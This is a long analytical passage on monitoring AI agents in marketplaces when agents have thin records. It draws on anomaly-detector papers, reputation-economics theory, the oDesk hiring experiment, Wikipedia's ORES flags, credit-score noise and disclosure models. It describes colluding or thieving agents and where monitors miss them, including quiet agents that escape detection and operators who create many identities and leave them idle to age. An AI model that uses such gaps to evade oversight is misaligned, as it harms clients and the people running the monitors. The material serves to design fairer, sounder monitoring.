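This design seems better suited to thin records. The monitor can detect a call to a forbidden tool without a baseline, even if it is the agent's first action. An agent that does nothing breaks no permission rule. However, the monitor can miss harm that stays within the rules, which is easier to cause if the developer gave the agent broad permissions or described its role vaguely. The monitor also needs access to evidence of the action, and He and colleagues assume it has privileged access to the system's records.

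Two case studies tested SentinelAgent, one on an email assistant and the other on Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. SentinelAgent detected unauthorised tool use and collusion between agents. This shows the approach can work, but two case studies are too few to estimate how often it would wrongly flag quiet agents or miss harmful ones.

There is no direct evidence on whether these detectors make more mistakes about quiet agents, because neither Pan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues break down their results by how much each agent spoke or how many links it had. Their communication patterns would allow a breakdown by links. In a star of eight agents, for example, the central agent is linked to seven others, and each outer agent is linked only to the centre.

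### Why agents with few links are harder to classify

Graph neural networks are often less accurate for nodes with few links, so anomaly detectors built on them might also be less accurate for agents that rarely interact. This problem is known as degree bias (a node's degree is its number of links). *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (Subramonian, Kang and Sun, 2024) reviewed 38 papers on the problem and found that many of the proposed explanations were poorly tested and some contradicted each other. It then developed its own analysis and tested it on eight real networks. A typical task was to predict a document's topic from its text and from the documents linked to it.

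Their argument starts from the margin, which is how strongly the network favours the right class over a wrong one. If the margin is positive on average, the probability of choosing the wrong class is at most

1 / (1 + R), where R = (average margin)² / (variance of the margin)

A node is therefore safer if its margin is large or steady. Links make the margin steadier because the network averages over a node's neighbours, and an average over many neighbours is less noisy than information from one.

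For a simplified network that looks only at direct neighbours, their result becomes

R ≥ B² / (2M(1 + 1/d))

Here, d is the number of links, B is the total average margin contributed by the node and its neighbours, and M is a cap on the noise. Suppose B²/2M is 4. A node with one link then has an R of at least 2, so its error rate is at most 33%. A node with 20 links has an R of at least 3.8, so its error rate is at most 21%. The true error rates could be much lower than these limits, but the limit is stricter for the well-connected node.

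The neighbours also have to be informative. Subramonian and colleagues found degree bias in networks where linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, but not in two networks, chameleon and squirrel, where linked nodes tend to differ in class. Having more neighbours doesn't necessarily help in those two, because the neighbours may point to the wrong class.

When the network takes a plain average over neighbours, nodes with few links end up more scattered, so more of them fall on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. Another common method, which gives less weight to neighbours that have many links, scatters these nodes less but places them closer to the boundary.

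This second method can also learn more slowly about nodes with few links. The limit on how much one training step can change a node's error grows with the square root of its number of links. All else being equal, the limit for a node with one link is a quarter of that for a node with 16. With enough training, though, the networks could classify nearly all the nodes they had trained on, so the bias on new nodes can't be explained simply by an inability to represent nodes with few links.

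A detector that expects linked agents to be alike could misjudge an agent with only one client. It may flag an honest agent whose only client is a thief, or overlook a thief whose only client is honest. The analysis assumes that every node is connected to the rest of the network, so it doesn't cover an agent with no links.

Methods that protect graph neural networks from tampering still leave them less accurate on nodes with few links. In *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who added misleading links to three standard test networks, at a rate of 25%, and compared accuracy on all nodes with accuracy on those with five links or fewer. On the Citeseer network, one defence correctly classified 62.7% of all nodes and 60.2% of those with five links or fewer.

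That was the largest gap in the comparison, and on the Pubmed network some methods did slightly better on the nodes with few links. However, the comparison understates the difference because the figure for all nodes includes those with few links, which are the majority, since the average node in these networks has only about four links.

Fang and colleagues' own defence, De2GNN, removes links between nodes that look very different. It then makes a first guess at each node's class and links the nodes that have few links to others that seem to be in the same class. In the Cora network, it classified 74.9% of the nodes with few links correctly, compared with 71.4% for the best existing defence.

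Using this approach to monitor agents could be risky. The extra links are guesses, and if the first guess about an agent is wrong, they may reinforce the mistake. Removing links between unlike nodes could also hurt the specialist, which has few links to lose and may have little in common with its clients.

### NeighborDiv's neutral score

Some detectors explicitly exclude agents with too few links. *NeighborDiv* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores a node by how varied its neighbours are. It measures the similarity between every pair of neighbours, calculates the variance of those similarities, and checks how far that variance is from the median for the whole network. Variance far above or below the median counts as abnormal. For example, a fraudulent account may deal with an odd mixture of unrelated people, while a bot may be surrounded by near copies of itself.

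A node with fewer than two neighbours has no pairs to compare, so Wei and colleagues give it a score of zero, the average for the nodes they can measure. They say this score means only that their method can't assess the node, not that the node is normal.

How much this matters depends on the network. In T-Finance, a dense financial network, 99.8% of nodes had at least two neighbours. Only 27.7% did in Questions, a network from a question-and-answer site, where 17,603 of the 48,921 nodes had no neighbours and 17,751 had one.

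Wei and colleagues' rule flags any node that scores more than one standard deviation above the average. The average is zero, so the threshold is always above zero, and a node with a neutral score can never reach it. The rule would therefore never falsely flag an honest agent with one link, but it would also miss every harmful one.

The neutral scores also make the rule stricter for the measured nodes. Those nodes' scores have a standard deviation of 1, but adding thousands of zeros lowers the standard deviation across all nodes. In Questions it falls to √0.277, or about 0.53, which nearly halves the threshold. The rule could therefore flag a well-connected node just because so many others had too few links to measure.

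An agent with exactly two neighbours has only one pair of neighbours to compare, and the variance of a single number is zero. Every such agent therefore gets the same score, whether its neighbours are nearly identical or have nothing in common. The formula scores these agents as if their neighbours were as uniform as possible, although the variance is zero only because there is too little data.

The choice of neutral value can noticeably change the results. Wei and colleagues also tried giving unmeasured nodes the median score instead of the average. On YelpChi, a network that includes fake reviews, the AUC was 54.7% with the median and 61.5% with the average. On Questions, it was 60.7% with the median and 58.3% with the average.

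This is probably because the average is higher than the median, so using it moves the unmeasured nodes up the ranking. That helps only if those nodes are anomalous more often than the ones they overtake, which was apparently true on YelpChi but not on Questions. No single neutral value therefore suits every network. Neither network consists of AI agents, so a monitor would have to find out which pattern its own agents follow.

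The method isn't very accurate overall, either. Its AUC averaged 64.7% over seven networks, ranging from 51.2% on a Reddit network to 91.1% on T-Finance, though that average was the highest of all the methods Wei and colleagues compared. Detectors may do much better on a small team of agents working on one task than on a large, varied network, which an open market would more closely resemble.

### How often a flag is right

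Test results can also make flags look more reliable than they would be in use, because tests usually contain many attackers. In one test, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of harmful messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful. If three in eight messages were harmful, as seems likely from the setup, it flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates but only one harmful message in 100, about half of its flags would be wrong.

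This effect is stronger for quiet agents if the detector is less accurate for them. As an invented example, suppose a marketplace has 4,000 quiet agents and 6,000 busy ones, and 1% of each group is harmful. Because the detector has little data on the quiet agents, it catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. For the busy agents, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%.

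| | Quiet agents | Busy agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmful | 40 | 60 |
| Harmful and flagged | 24 | 54 |
| Harmful and missed | 16 | 6 |
| Honest but flagged | 396 | 119 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 6% | about 31% |

About 6% of flagged quiet agents are harmful (24 of 420), compared with 31% of flagged busy agents (54 of 173). An investigator would have to check about 18 flagged quiet agents to find one that was harmful, but only about three flagged busy agents. If the marketplace automatically blocked every flagged agent, it would shut out one in ten honest quiet agents.

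A clean result is also less reassuring for quiet agents. Of the 3,580 quiet agents without a flag, 16 are harmful (about 0.45%), compared with 6 of 5,827 busy agents (about 0.10%). Quiet agents make up 40% of this marketplace but account for 77% of the false flags and 73% of the missed deceivers, even though they are no more likely to be harmful.

If the detector is to catch 60% of harmful quiet agents and be right in 31% of its flags on quiet agents, it can wrongly flag only about 1.3% of the honest ones. That would require better evidence, because a stricter threshold would also catch fewer harmful agents.

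How often a flag on a quiet agent is right also depends heavily on how common harmful agents are. If 5% of the quiet agents were harmful instead of 1%, 24% of their flags would be right, with no change in the detector. Someone who knows the detector's error rates but not this share can't tell how seriously to take a flag.

Across the whole marketplace, the detector catches 78% of harmful agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A buyer who saw only those two figures couldn't tell that most of the errors involve quiet agents.

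## Do honest newcomers and low-activity accounts pay a penalty?

In theory and in studies of people, honest newcomers often face a penalty. Some of it is accidental, like the extra false flags in the detector example above. But a community may also treat newcomers badly on purpose, to stop cheats from starting again under a new name. The theory applies to any account, but the measurements come from freelancers, Wikipedia editors and mortgage applicants, not AI agents. They also show more about new accounts than about old, rarely active ones.

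### Why a community might charge newcomers

A bad reputation only hurts an agent that keeps its name. If agents can freely create new identities and the community treats newcomers the same as established members, a cheat can avoid lasting consequences by whitewashing, which means starting over under a new name.

Feldman and Chuang, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how tit-for-tat fares against whitewashers, who keep taking new identities. Tit-for-tat cooperates with a stranger and then copies the other party's last move. A whitewasher always appears to be a stranger, so tit-for-tat cooperates with it every time. Feldman and Chuang found that tit-for-tat isn't stable against whitewashers unless new identities cost enough.

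Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe another way to keep people honest when anyone can easily take a new name. Newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members for a while. An established member that cheats and changes its name has to accept that treatment again.

Suppose an established agent earns 3 a round and can cheat a partner for a one-time gain of 5 on top of that. The community pays newcomers only 2 a round for their first five rounds and doesn't trust them with anything worth stealing until those rounds are over.

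| Over six rounds | Stays honest | Cheats in round one, then returns under a new name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers treated like everyone else | 18 | 23 |
| Newcomers pay dues of 1 for five rounds | 18 | 18 |

The cheat gains 5 and then loses 5 in dues, so cheating brings no net gain. Without dues, the cheat would keep the 5 and could do the same again in every later round.

Every honest entrant also loses 5. If 100 agents join and one of them would cheat given the chance, the other 99 lose 495 of the 500 in dues. Established members may gain part of this through cheap work, but the rest is wasted.

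The dues also have to grow if cheats are impatient or hard to catch. If each round is worth 5% less than the last, five rounds of dues are worth only 4.3 to a cheat deciding today, so the community has to require a sixth. If partners notice only half the cheating, the dues have to double to 10 rounds. Honest entrants have to go through the extra rounds too.

The community needs the dues to deter established members from cheating and coming back as newcomers, so it would need them even if it knew that 99% of newcomers were honest. A monitor's prior, by contrast, should rise with evidence that newcomers are generally honest.

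Friedman and Resnick prove that, under their assumptions, no rule that spares honest newcomers can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. Their model has a large number of players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change identities and each have a small chance of making a mistake. The result covers every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

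A community could welcome newcomers and threaten to stop as soon as anybody cheated. It might never have to carry out the threat if nobody cheated by accident, but if players sometimes did, it would have to sooner or later, and honest newcomers would suffer again.

The theorem also assumes that identities are free. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on this model from the University of Luxembourg, lists payments for identifiers as one possible solution. An entry fee can deter whitewashing as dues do, and a refundable deposit would cost an honest newcomer less.

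When a community sets dues as a number of dealings, they fall most heavily on agents that rarely work. The specialist from the marketplace example, at two jobs a year, would need two and a half years to complete five rounds of dues. After four jobs, it would have lost 4 of a possible 12, a third of its income, and would still have one round left. The busy agent, which is just as honest, would have lost 5 of a possible 1,500.

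### What a first public rating is worth to a freelancer

The theory explains why newcomers might get a worse deal, but not how large the penalty is in practice. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, measured such a penalty by hiring freelancers at random and tracking what happened to them.

The experiment took place in 2010 on oDesk, an online marketplace where employers hire people to work remotely. Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job, and 3,767 applied at $3 an hour or less. Pallais selected 952 of them by lottery for a job and used the other 2,815 as a control group. Each worker who completed the job got a public rating from one to five, based on measured speed, accuracy and punctuality. Half of the selected workers were also eligible for a detailed review giving these measurements, while the other half could get only a sentence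 saying it had been a pleasure to work with them.

The table shows what workers earned in the two months afterwards, leaving out the experimental job itself.

| Group | Found any work | Average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier oDesk job, not selected | 12% | $10 |
| No earlier oDesk job, selected, bland review | 30% | $27 |
| Earlier oDesk jobs, not selected | 55% | $121 |
| Earlier oDesk jobs, selected, bland review | 53% | $101 |
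| Earlier oDesk jobs, selected, detailed review | 69% | $187 |

For workers without a record, one short job nearly tripled both their chance of finding work and their earnings. A lottery decided who got the job, so differences in ability between the groups can't explain this. The same job with the same kind of review made no significant difference to workers who already had a record, even though their median was only four earlier jobs, as many as the specialist has done. Most of the penalty therefore seems to come from having no record at all, although workers who have found four jobs are probably also better on average than those who have found none.

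Pallais checked whether the job helped workers by giving them practice or by showing other employers that someone had hired them. Ten hours of data entry is very little practice. Other employers could see the hire as soon as the job began, but could not see the rating until nine to eleven days later. During that gap, the selected workers were no more likely than the control group to get other jobs. They became more likely to get them once the ratings appeared, so the benefit came from the public rating.

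Among workers with a rating of four or five, the detailed review raised average earnings by $24, but a review that disclosed a missed deadline lowered earnings by $35. For workers without a record, the detailed review did no better on average than the bland one. The experiment also provides little evidence on detailed criticism of poor work, because the university's ethics committee allowed detailed reviews only for workers rated four or higher.

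Employers had some reason to avoid newcomers, so a monitoring system that rates unknown agents lower isn't necessarily unfair. About 18% of the selected workers, most of whom were new, never logged any hours or returned the file. Another 5% charged for their time but never sent the data, and 30% of those who sent it had filled in more than a third of the cells incorrectly.

According to Pallais, the penalty is wasteful because the employer pays to find out whether a newcomer is any good, while most of the benefit goes to the worker, who can then charge other employers more. A newcomer would often gain by paying for that first chance, but oDesk didn't allow wages below zero. Employers therefore hire too few newcomers. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 on each hire, and selected workers (with or without earlier jobs) earned about $20 more over the next two months and about $66 more over six.

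Pallais also checked whether the selected workers had simply taken jobs from others. She compared the marketplace's 74 job categories and found that total employment rose in the categories the experiment affected most, relative to the others, while wages fell. This suggests that the gains weren't all at other workers' expense. The evidence is weaker than the main result because the affected categories weren't chosen at random.

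Newer research shows that freelancers bid low to get that first chance. *Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) examined a large online labour platform and found that new workers start with low bids and raise them once they have experience and public reviews. The discount resembles dues, although nobody imposes it as a punishment. Low bids can also harm other workers by taking jobs from them.

Some newcomers may be reluctant to ask for less than the advertised budget. In a survey of 481 new freelancers from 37 low- and middle-income countries, described on Development Impact, a World Bank blog, 44% believed that doing so would make employers suspect poor work.

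### What happened when Wikipedia flagged edits

Unlike employers, who can turn newcomers away without looking at their work, Wikipedia lets anyone edit most pages, and other editors then decide whether to revert (undo) the change. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) examined whether automatic flags made those decisions harsher for editors without an account or a profile.

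The study covered 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. A machine-learning system called ORES scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. If the score passed one of three thresholds, for "maybe", "likely" and "very likely" damaging, a tool called RCFilters put a coloured mark next to the edit in the list that volunteers check. The list also showed whether the editor had an account, and whether a registered editor had written a user page, which is Wikipedia's version of a profile. Experienced volunteers often treat a missing account or user page as a warning sign.

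TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design because flagged edits are worse on average, so a plain comparison with unflagged edits would mislead. They looked only at edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold should be about equally good, but only those above it are flagged, so the flag probably causes any sudden jump in reverts there.

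The flags had large effects. These are the study's estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
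| Maybe damaging | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, volunteers reverted edits from people without accounts two to three times as often as edits with similar scores from registered editors. With a "likely damaging" flag, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. Volunteers seem to have given registered editors the benefit of the doubt until the flag made them look more closely.

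The comparison by user page showed the opposite. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a flag widened the gap between registered editors with and without a user page from less than 2 points to almost 11. At the two higher thresholds, the study detected no difference between these groups. A missing user page is a better sign that an editor is new than a missing account, since most committed editors write a user page early on and somebody without an account may have edited for years. The flags may well have made things worse for actual newcomers.

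Many of these edits really were damaging, though, so a revert isn't necessarily a mistake. To look for mistaken reverts, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid one. For edits by people without accounts, the share of reverts undone this way fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%. They read this as a sign that flags made reverts more accurate. They detected no change for registered editors without a user page.

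That reading is reasonable for each revert but less reassuring for each edit, because flags also led to many more reverts. Multiplying the two estimates for people without accounts gives about 10 contested reverts per 1,000 edits just below the threshold and about 14 just above it. An honest editor without an account was therefore somewhat more likely to have a good edit undone if it was flagged, even though each revert was slightly more likely to be right. Contested reverts are an imperfect count of mistakes, since a wrongly undone edit may go unnoticed.

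People without accounts made 87% of the edits near the "likely damaging" threshold. If the English estimates held for all of those edits, nearly four in five of the extra reverts would have been of edits by people without accounts, even though the flag had a larger effect on each edit by a registered editor.

The design has other limits. Flags near a threshold are close to random, but having an account isn't, so another difference between the groups could explain why flags affected them differently. ORES was biased against both groups, and more strongly against people without accounts. The results apply only near the thresholds. At the highest threshold, the pattern for accounts reversed, and flags raised the odds of a revert more for people without accounts. That result is less reliable because bots reverted edits at that level on some editions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare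 Wikipedia before and after the system arrived, but reverts varied too much over time for them to measure an overall effect.

### A noisy score and a biased score

The Wikipedia study compares how volunteers treated edits with similar scores, so it can't show whether the scores themselves are less reliable for some people. Researchers have studied that question in more detail for credit scores. Many borrowers have a "thin file", a credit history that is short or includes few loans.

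A score is biased if it is off in one direction, like a scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. It is noisy if it is right on average but scattered, as when a scale reads up to two kilos too high or too low at random. Bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it, but correcting noise takes more information about each person.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for both in US mortgage lending, using the credit records of 50 million people. Lenders never see how rejected applicants would have repaid, just as a client never sees the work of an agent it didn't hire. So Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected applicants later fell behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

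The credit score was less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. Its AUC (the measure used for XG-Guard, where random guessing gives 0.5) was 0.81 for minority applicants and 0.86 for others, and 0.79 for low-income applicants and 0.87 for others. Thin files partly explain the gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

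Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group to test whether the gap in AUC arose because the scoring formula suited the majority better than the minority. They also tried giving both groups equal weight in training. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.003. Differences in the files explained about half of the gap. Those differences include past defaults and loan types as well as how thin the files were, so thinness alone explains less than half.

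To estimate how much harm the noise does, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender that combines the credit score with other information. In the model, the standard deviation of the score's noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They then calculated what would happen if the score were equally precise for everyone and nothing else changed.

| | Minority applicants, now | Minority applicants, with equal precision | Low-income applicants, now | Low-income applicants, with equal precision |
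| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Wrongful rejections | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrongful approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

A decision is "wrongful" here if the lender would have decided differently knowing the applicant's true risk. More precise scores help some groups with poor records but not others. Making scores equally precise across groups would close almost half of the 17-point approval gap for minority applicants and reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. For low-income applicants, it would hardly change approvals and would raise the rate of wrongful rejections, though these estimates are less certain because the statistical method had less information to use for that group.

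These figures are model estimates, not experimental results, and they don't include a separate estimate of how many approvals would be lost to a score biased in one direction. The closest evidence on bias is that the refitted models didn't close the gap and that, at the edge of approval, minority and other borrowers defaulted at similar rates (6.9% and 6.3%). If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, those who were barely approved should have defaulted less often than other borrowers who were barely approved.

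A short credit history also lowers a person's score by itself, and one or two late payments do outsized damage to it, according to an article about the study reposted by Giving Compass, a philanthropy site.

### When noise hurts and when it helps

Noise alone can lower approvals, even though it pushes as many scores up as down. This happens because a sensible monitor gives less weight to a noisy score and moves its estimate towards the group average, as in the shrinkage rule described earlier. Whether approvals fall depends on where the threshold is.

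Suppose agents' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The monitor's estimate moves 80% of the way from the average to an agent's score if the agent has a long record, but only 40% of the way if the record is thin. An agent that scores 65 then gets an estimate of 62 with a long record and 56 with a thin one.

| Threshold | Agents that deserve admission | Admitted with long records | Admitted with thin records |
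| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 16% | 13% | 6% |
| 40 | 84% | 87% | 94% |

The two groups have exactly the same quality, but noise in the thin records affects which agents are admitted. With a strict threshold of 60, a thin record cuts an agent's chance of admission by more than half, which can penalise honest agents. With a lenient threshold of 40, the monitor admits almost every agent with a thin record, including most of the harmful ones it should have kept out.

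Lenders approved well under half of minority mortgage applicants, so those results fit the strict case. A marketplace that admits only the best agents for valuable jobs would probably treat agents with thin records similarly, while one that admits nearly every agent would have the opposite problem.

### Which findings carry over to AI agents

The argument for dues carries over to AI agents best, because it depends only on incentives and the price of a new name. New names for agents are very cheap, as the bulk registrations on Ethereum show. However, dues work by taking money from whoever profits from the cheating, usually the agent's operator. They don't prevent harm caused by an unreliable model or by an outsider who has taken control of the agent.

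Copying also weakens dues that consist only of waiting. An operator can register 1,000 identities today, leave them idle, and in six months have 1,000 aged accounts, after the same wait as a newcomer with one account. Dues that require money or work for each identity don't have this problem, since 1,000 identities require 1,000 times as much. A marketplace that rewards age alone would delay honest newcomers without doing much to stop a patient cheat.

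Requiring newcomers to work for free is harder to use as a deterrent when the stakes are high. At the median x402 payment of one cent, a newcomer would have to do 100,000 typical jobs for free before the pay it gave up matched the gain from a $1,000 theft. Limiting what newcomers may handle is a more practical way to protect large sums.

The freelancer experiment applies only partly to AI agents. A client can often run an agent on a sample task for a few cents, whereas Pallais had to pay for hours of work and spend time managing it. An operator can also offer the first jobs free or even pay clients to try its agent, which oDesk workers could not do. Both should make the penalty for having no record smaller than it was for freelancers. But a sample task mostly tests whether an agent can do the work, and gives little evidence of how it behaves when it has a chance to steal.

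The finding about public ratings probably applies to agents. Selected freelancers gained nothing until other employers could see their rating, and an agent whose good work appears only in a client's private log is in the same position. A rating also has to be credible to help. On oDesk, only an employer that had hired the worker could leave one, but on the ERC-8004 registries almost any account can rate any agent. A first rating there is worth much less, so honest newcomers may find it harder to escape the penalty than the freelancers did.

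If the specialist's developer launches a second copy under a new name, the copy starts with an empty record, even though the program has already done four good jobs. Ignoring those jobs wastes evidence, but a monitor can use the first copy's record only if it can verify that both copies run the same model with the same instructions and tools, and that nobody changes them later.

We can infer little about AI agents from the Wikipedia percentages, because those figures depend on the site's volunteers, its thresholds and the kinds of edits people make. But Wikipedia's example shows that a monitor can assess an action on its merits without any information about who took it. This worked on Wikipedia because every edit is fully visible and a person decides what to do about a flag. It would work less well for an agent whose actions the monitor can't observe, or in a system that blocks flagged agents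 automatically.

The credit study's percentages don't carry over to AI agents either, but its warning about better models does. A more sophisticated formula can't tell two agents apart if both have left almost no trace. Borrowers with thin files have to wait years to build a credit history unless a lender takes a chance on them. In an article republished by Stanford's business school, Blattner suggested that banks could deliberately lend to some people with relatively low scores to see who repays. A marketplace could run the same kind of trial with AI agents, faster and at less risk, by giving small jobs to randomly chosen newcomers.

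There is the least direct evidence on established agents that rarely work, because none of these studies followed accounts that had a good record and then went quiet. The freelancers with a median of four earlier jobs gained little from one more ordinary rating, which suggests that even a short public record can remove much of the penalty. But their market kept old ratings on display. An agent whose ratings fade within days or weeks, as they do under Cairn, would have to rebuild its record after every quiet spell.

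## When is silence a sign of bad intent?

An agent that ignores a request for its logs, publishes no test results or contributes nothing to a group discussion might be hiding something, but it might also be idle, slow, broken or unsure of the answer. A monitor with almost no evidence about the agent may still treat its silence as a warning.

Probability theory gives a clear rule for when silence should count against an agent, and work in economics and distributed computing explains why it often shouldn't. That work is theoretical, except for one system that computer scientists built and tested on ordinary networked machines. There is much less direct evidence: a laboratory experiment with people, a study of discussions between language models, and 21 party games in which people played with one language model.

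### A test for silence

Silence counts against an agent only if harmful agents are silent more often than honest ones. Bayes' rule also gives the size of the effect:

odds of harm after silence = odds before × P(silent | harmful) / P(silent | honest)

Suppose a marketplace asks 10,000 agents for the log of their last job, and 100 of them are harmful. If 60% of the harmful agents and 20% of the honest ones don't reply, harmful agents are three times as likely to stay silent. The silent agents would then include 60 harmful and 1,980 honest ones. A silent agent would have a 2.9% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for all agents, but 97% of the silent agents would be honest.

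Other kinds of silence can have no effect or count in the agent's favour. The percentages in this table are invented, and each case starts from a 1% chance that the agent is harmful.

| Kind of silence | Harmful agents silent | Honest agents silent | Ratio | Chance of harm after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reply to a request for its log | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2.9% |
| A specialist with no jobs this week | 96% | 96% | 1 | 1.0% |
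| No unsolicited messages this week | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 0.3% |

The specialist from the marketplace example does two jobs a year, so it is idle in about 96% of weeks. A harmful agent posing as a specialist would be idle about as often, so the monitor can't use an idle week to tell them apart. The last row concerns thieves that find victims by messaging strangers. Most honest agents have no reason to message strangers, but an agent that doesn't is less likely to be one of those thieves.

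*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives general definitions that match these three cases. News about a seller is neutral if it is equally likely whatever the seller's quality, good if it is more likely the better the seller is, and bad if it is less likely the better the seller is. In one of the paper's examples, a period without failure is good news about a system whose failure rate is unknown. The monitor's prior doesn't affect whether news is good or bad, but it does affect how worried the monitor should be afterwards, because of the base-rate effect described for anomaly detectors.

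The rule also implies that silence can be strong evidence of harm only where honest agents are rarely silent. No more than 100% of harmful agents can be silent, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of honest agents that are silent. About 95% of agents on Ethereum's ERC-8004 registry have no rating. If honest agents lack ratings at that rate, having no rating can multiply the odds of harm by at most 1.05, which would raise a 1% chance to 1.05%.

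Repeated silence is also easy to overcount. If each missed reply were independent, a second one would multiply the odds by 3 again and bring the chance of harm to about 8%. But if the agent runs in a sandbox that blocks outside requests, it will miss all of them for the same reason, so a second missed reply shouldn't change the odds.

Nobody seems to have measured how often harmful and harmless AI agents are quiet in a real market, so a monitor that penalises silence usually relies on a guess about the ratio of the two rates. That ratio may also change once operators learn how the monitor uses silence, since a harmful agent can choose how quiet to be.

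### Why silence can imply the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that silence should sometimes count heavily against a seller. The economist Milgrom developed the same argument separately.

Suppose five operators each offer an agent whose work is worth $100, $80, $60, $40 or $20 a job. Each operator knows its own agent's value and can prove it at no cost by showing a verified log. Clients know all this and pay what they expect the work to be worth.

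1. If nobody shows a log, clients offer everyone the average, $60. The operators with agents worth $100 and $80 do better by showing theirs.
2. Clients now know that the silent agents are worth $60, $40 or $20, so they offer $40. The $60 operator shows its log.
3. The remaining two average $30, so the $40 operator shows its log too.
4. Only the $20 agent is left, and clients treat silence as proof that an agent is worth $20.

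In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one, and he can be vague, but he can't lie. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything. This holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

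A client who sees three excellent job logs learns much less if the operator could have picked them from 500. The client needs to know how many logs exist before counting the missing ones against the agent.

Even where the argument holds, it concerns the agent's quality rather than its intent. An operator may hide a log because its agent is mediocre. Clients would be right to expect poor work from that agent but would have no particular reason to expect theft.

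### When disclosure is costly

Most of the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* don't provide a detailed log of actions with visible reasoning. By the argument above, clients should assume the worst about most of them. But developers may not provide these logs because keeping and sharing them costs money, or because they may contain confidential information.

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a cost, some sellers with fairly good news stay silent too. Suppose the value of agents' work is spread evenly between $0 and $100 a job, and proving it costs c dollars a job. If every agent whose work is worth less than t dollars stays silent, clients offer silent agents the average, t/2. An agent whose work is worth exactly t earns the same whether it proves this or stays silent, so t − c = t/2, and t = 2c.

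If disclosure costs $10, agents worth less than $20 stay silent and clients offer them $10. If it costs $30, agents worth less than $60 stay silent. If it costs $50 or more, no agent discloses, so clients learn nothing from an agent's silence.

Fixed costs make this worse for agents that rarely work. Suppose a yearly audit costs $60. An agent that does 250 jobs a year pays 24 cents a job, so only busy agents worth less than 48 cents a job would stay silent. The specialist does two jobs a year, so it pays $30 a job. Silent agents like the specialist could be worth up to $60 a job, and would average $30. A client who judged them by the standard for busy agents would conclude that their work was almost worthless.

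The specialist may have another honest reason to keep its logs private. It audits payment systems, so the logs could describe security holes in its clients' software.

### When an agent has nothing to show

A newcomer can't disclose a record it doesn't have. Dye studied this problem in 1985, using a model in which sellers sometimes have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Sellers with bad evidence can then stay silent and be mistaken for sellers with none.

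Take agents worth between $0 and $100 a job again, and let disclosure be free. A share q of them, unrelated to quality, have no evidence. Agents with evidence reveal it if they are worth more than v, the price clients offer silent agents. For clients to be right on average, v has to equal the average value of all silent agents:

v = [50q + (1 − q)(v/100)(v/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(v/100)]

The solution is v = 100√q / (1 + √q). The share of silent agents that truly have nothing to show is √q.

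| Agents with no evidence | What clients offer a silent agent | Silent agents that truly have no evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $9 | 10% |
| 10% | $24 | 32% |
| 50% | $41 | 71% |
| 90% | $49 | 95% |

Agents without evidence are worth $50 on average in every row. When they are rare, most silent agents are hiding bad results, so clients offer silent agents far less than $50. When they are common, clients offer silent agents close to $50, including those hiding bad results. Public registries look more like the bottom rows of the table, since most of their entries have no rating.

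Honest agents without evidence therefore face some distrust because other agents conceal their records. Clients could reduce this distrust if they could verify that an agent really has no record, for example from a trustworthy registration date. But a recent date is weak proof, because an agent with a bad record can re-register under a new identity, which is called whitewashing.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a related case where a seller tests a product and occasionally gets an inconclusive result. The seller announces a good result and stays silent about a bad one. If tests were always conclusive, buyers would take silence to mean low quality. Because some are inconclusive, buyers think slightly better of a silent seller, which benefits a seller with a bad result.

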